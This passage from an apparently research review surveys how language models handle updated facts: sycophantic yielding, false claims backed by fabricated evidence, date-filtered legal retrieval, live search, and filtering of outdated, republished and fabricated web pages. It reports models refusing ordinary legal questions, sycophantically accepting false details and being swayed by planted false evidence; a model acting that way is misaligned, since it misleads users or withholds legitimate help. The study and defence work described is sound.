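The two behaviors may be hard to separate because they depend on some of the same parts of the model. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior and found that the two sets shared 38% to 90% of their neurons, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues found that disabling weights behind sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

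The researchers also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it answers. After they removed the overlap between the directions for yielding and updating, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. The gains were modest. For Qwen3-8B, the best setting improved updating by 1.3 points, or about one answer.

The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that copied every note would have a perfect updating rate. The experiment can therefore show that a method stops a model from using good evidence, but not that a model can tell good evidence from bad.

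### Warnings about fabricated evidence

A different approach is to warn the model about a suspicious text before it reads it. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,800 false claims made by distorting real news articles. GPT-4.1 wrote evidence for each claim and revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts. Other models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

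The defence, called Deceptive Intent Shielding, has an analyst model describe the deceptive intent behind the evidence and puts that description in front of it. The table shows average belief in the subtlest third of the false claims:

| Prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1.94 | 2.39 | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| With fabricated evidence | 3.91 | 4.07 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
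| With evidence and a warning by GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.71 |
| With evidence and a warning by GPT-5 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.36 |
| With evidence and a warning by Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 3.59 | 3.52 | 3.45 |

Every warning reduced belief in the claim, but none brought it back to its level when the claim appeared without evidence. GPT-4.1 gave the most effective warnings, perhaps because it had also written the evidence. A defender usually won't have access to the model that wrote a false text. Without a warning, reasoning raised Qwen-turbo's belief from 3.36 to 4.05.

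The main experiments contain only false claims, so they don't measure how often a warning would make a model reject a true update. In a check of whether models can recognize the intent, GPT-5 identified about 99% of the fabricated texts as supporting their claims. That doesn't settle the question either, because a genuine announcement also supports its claim. Wan and colleagues show that warnings make models more cautious, but a good remedy also needs to let models accept true updates.

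### Filtering laws by date

*Asking For An Old Friend*, a study of German statutes, comes closer to measuring both whether models make right changes and whether they avoid wrong ones. Some of its questions require a law that changed after the model's training. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a lease termination in February 2025, and objections by email had become valid only that January. Other questions require an older version of the law. In one, police ordered a blood sample from a driver without asking a judge in March 2017, which didn't become lawful until that August. A model that always applied the newest law would get these older cases wrong.

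The remedy is a date filter. Software reads the date of the facts from the question and removes every version of the law that wasn't in force then. The system then selects relevant paragraphs from what remains, either by their similarity to the question or by having the model choose from the law's table of contents. The table shows results for questions about a single provision:

| Correct legal outcome (%) | Model alone | Web search | Date filter, by similarity | Date filter, by table of contents |
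|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law, GPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| New law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Older law, GPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Older law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Older law, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.3 |

The date filter beat the model alone and web search in every comparison, for new and older law. It removes the versions of a law that don't apply, so the model doesn't have to choose between versions. The researchers report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter, but give no figures. How the system selected paragraphs from the valid versions seems to matter less.

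The figures for the model alone probably underestimate what it knows. It had instructions to answer only from supplied legal texts but received none, and Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about older law. Some correct outcomes were probably lucky, though, since many questions had only two plausible answers. GPT-5.1 alone got 40.0% of the outcomes right but never gave fully correct reasoning. With the filter, its reasoning was fully correct in 46% to 50% of answers.

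The study used different models for new and older law, so it doesn't show both scores for any one model. For the method to work, the question must also state when the facts occurred, and the database must record when each version applied. Laws suit the method unusually well because most web pages have no such record.

### Does live search solve the problem?

Live search makes chatbots much more accurate on recent facts, but it leaves many errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Shen, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. On the North American questions, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots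 had to answer without being given options.

The benefit of search varied more between models on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions that often required combining several sources. With search, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 15.3% to 17.4% for Gemma-4-31B.

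A model can answer wrongly after a search because the search missed the current source or because the model failed to use it. To tell these apart, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then reran the model with only the right sources. If it still failed, they attributed the error to misreading. If it succeeded, they added the other pages and ran it again, and they attributed any failure in that run to distraction by those pages. A question could fail both the search check and a later test.

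Most failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest systems, were errors in using the evidence. In most of these errors, the model could answer from the right source by itself but not when conflicting pages accompanied it, so better search alone wouldn't fix them.

Shen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for news. They attributed 38.8% of errors to finding no adequate source and 32.7% to using a source that covered the same topic but gave different details. In one case, an English source said Indians made up 10% to 12% of the world's merchant mariners, while the BBC Hindi article the question was based on said 7%.

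The two results are compatible because the questions were different. The news questions usually asked for one detail from one recent article, so the main difficulty was finding an article with that detail. Hu and colleagues used harder questions, many selected because strong models had failed on them, and the search results often contained conflicting versions of a fact. The methods also differ. Shen and colleagues had three language models classify the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. Rerunning a model with the right source, as Hu and colleagues did, is a more direct test of whether it could have used that source.

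Search also offers limited protection when the false update is in the question itself. Shen and colleagues changed one detail in some of the news questions, for instance by attributing a statistic to the wrong organization. Accuracy for four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged or corrected 78% of the false details but chose the right answer only 46% of the time.

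### Removing misleading pages

If distraction is the problem, removing misleading pages before the model answers should help. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed sets of pages, so that changes in search results couldn't affect the comparison. They added several kinds of misleading page to the right sources:

- Outdated pages, which had once been correct.
- Off-target pages, often newer than the right source, which answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world.
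- Republished pages, which were outdated pages with a new date.
- Fabricated pages, which were copies of the right source with a false answer.

In the filtering method, a model judged each page's relevance and reliability and passed on only those it accepted. The table gives accuracy without and with this step:

| Accuracy (%, unfiltered → filtered) | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
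| Right sources only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 → 62.5 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 56.8 → 61.1 |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 → 52.8 | 61.8 → 58.3 | 51.4 → 55.9 |
| With all four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1 → 57.6 | 43.1 → 59.0 | 34.8 → 19.8 |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0 → 43.1 | 34.7 → 43.1 | 28.6 → 18.9 |

Outdated pages alone did much less damage than the full mixture. Choosing the newest page often avoids an outdated one, but fails when an old claim has a new date or a newer page answers a different question. A remedy tested only on outdated pages could therefore seem more effective than it is.

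Asking models to filter their sources helped GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8-27B against republished and fabricated pages, but not reliably against outdated and off-target ones. It greatly lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the full mixture of pages, so filtering works only if the model is good at it. Ranking the pages by relevance and date had no consistent benefit, and neither did extracting each page's answer, date and source into a structured record.

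Hiding web addresses lowered the three models' scores by 6 to 9 points when they read all the pages directly. The fabricated and republished pages had suspicious addresses such as totally-real-news.info, so addresses may help less when a false page appears on an ordinary-looking site.

### A matched test

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, proposes testing each method on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. Applied to recent information, this means asking the same question with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to answer it.

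The need for all three is clearest for methods that make a model rely more on a passage. Some of them compare the probability of each possible next word with and without the passage:

score(w) = a·ln p₊(w) − b·ln p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the probability of word w with the passage, p₋ is its probability without it, and a and b set the strength of the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage stating that NATO has 33 members raises the probability of "33" from 0.02 to 0.40 and lowers that of "32" from 0.90 to 0.55. With a = 2 and b = 1, "33" scores 2.1 and "32" scores −1.1. The method therefore selects "33", although the model still gives "32" a higher probability with the passage. This would improve the answer if the passage were true, but the method would make the same choice if it were false.

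A matched test could use a model whose training ended in 2023 and which answers that NATO has 31 members. The verified update would be an official announcement that Sweden has become the 32nd member. The false update would be an article of similar length and style, from a less reliable source, that gives the number as 33. The insufficient evidence would be a recent article about a NATO meeting that doesn't give the number of members or mention any new ones. The model should change its answer to 32 in the first case. In the other two, it should keep its answer or explain that it can't confirm the current number.

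Suppose that researchers test four versions of a model on 100 such questions:

| Version (invented results, %) | Accepts verified update | Accepts false update | Adopts a new answer on insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| More stubborn | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| More compliant | 95 | 85 | 30 |
| Better judgement | 82 | 20 | 5 |

A test needs both false and verified updates, because the stubborn version would rank first on false updates alone and the compliant version would do best on verified updates alone. When both are tested, the stubborn version accepts verified updates 20 points more often than false ones, the same gap as in the original version. It is harder to persuade but no better at telling true updates from false ones. The gap is 62 points for the version with better judgement.

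The gap between how often a model accepts verified updates and how often it accepts false ones is an incomplete score, because it must shrink towards zero when the model accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of each remedy and check which one leads the model to accept the fewest false updates while still accepting, say, 80% of verified ones. The insufficient-evidence condition tests whether a model changes its answer just because the prompt contains something recent. Researchers should also count refusals separately, because a model that declines half the questions could halve its wrong answers without judging the other half any better.

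The test is fair only if the model has a way to tell the two updates apart, such as the source or a contradiction with something it knows. The verified answers also need regular checking. Of the annotation errors Hu and colleagues found in their questions, 76% arose because the answer had changed since someone recorded it.

### What to do in a prompt

The most useful addition to a prompt is the source that applies and the period it covers. For a legal question, this means giving the date of the facts and the version of the law in force on that date. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the larger models also did far better when the prompt stated when an old position had ended than when it gave dates alone. Without a source, if the model has probably learned about the change, putting "as of" and the date in the question is the better-supported choice.

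It is safer to leave guesses out of a question, because chatbots often build on a false detail instead of correcting it. A user who is unsure where an estimate came from can ask "Which organization produced this estimate?" instead of naming one from memory. For a half-remembered update, "How many members does NATO have now?" is safer than "NATO has 33 members now, right?", which suggests a wrong number.

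When a prompt includes several pages, it makes sense to keep their sources visible and to remove copies known to be outdated, even if they have a new date. Asking the model to filter the pages first helped two of the three models in Hu and colleagues' study but made the third much worse, so it is worth testing on the particular model being used. Other instructions have had mixed results. Telling models to ignore an irrelevant date barely helped, giving them principles for weighing evidence helped some models, and having them reason before answering reduced some errors but not others.

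A general warning to distrust updates will probably prevent some wrong changes, but nobody has shown that it leaves right ones alone. It makes most sense where accepting a false update would do more harm than missing a true one. A citation isn't enough to show that an answer is correct, since the chatbots that cited sources most often in Shen and colleagues' study weren't reliably more accurate. For an important fact, users should open the cited page and check that it gives the exact detail for the right date.
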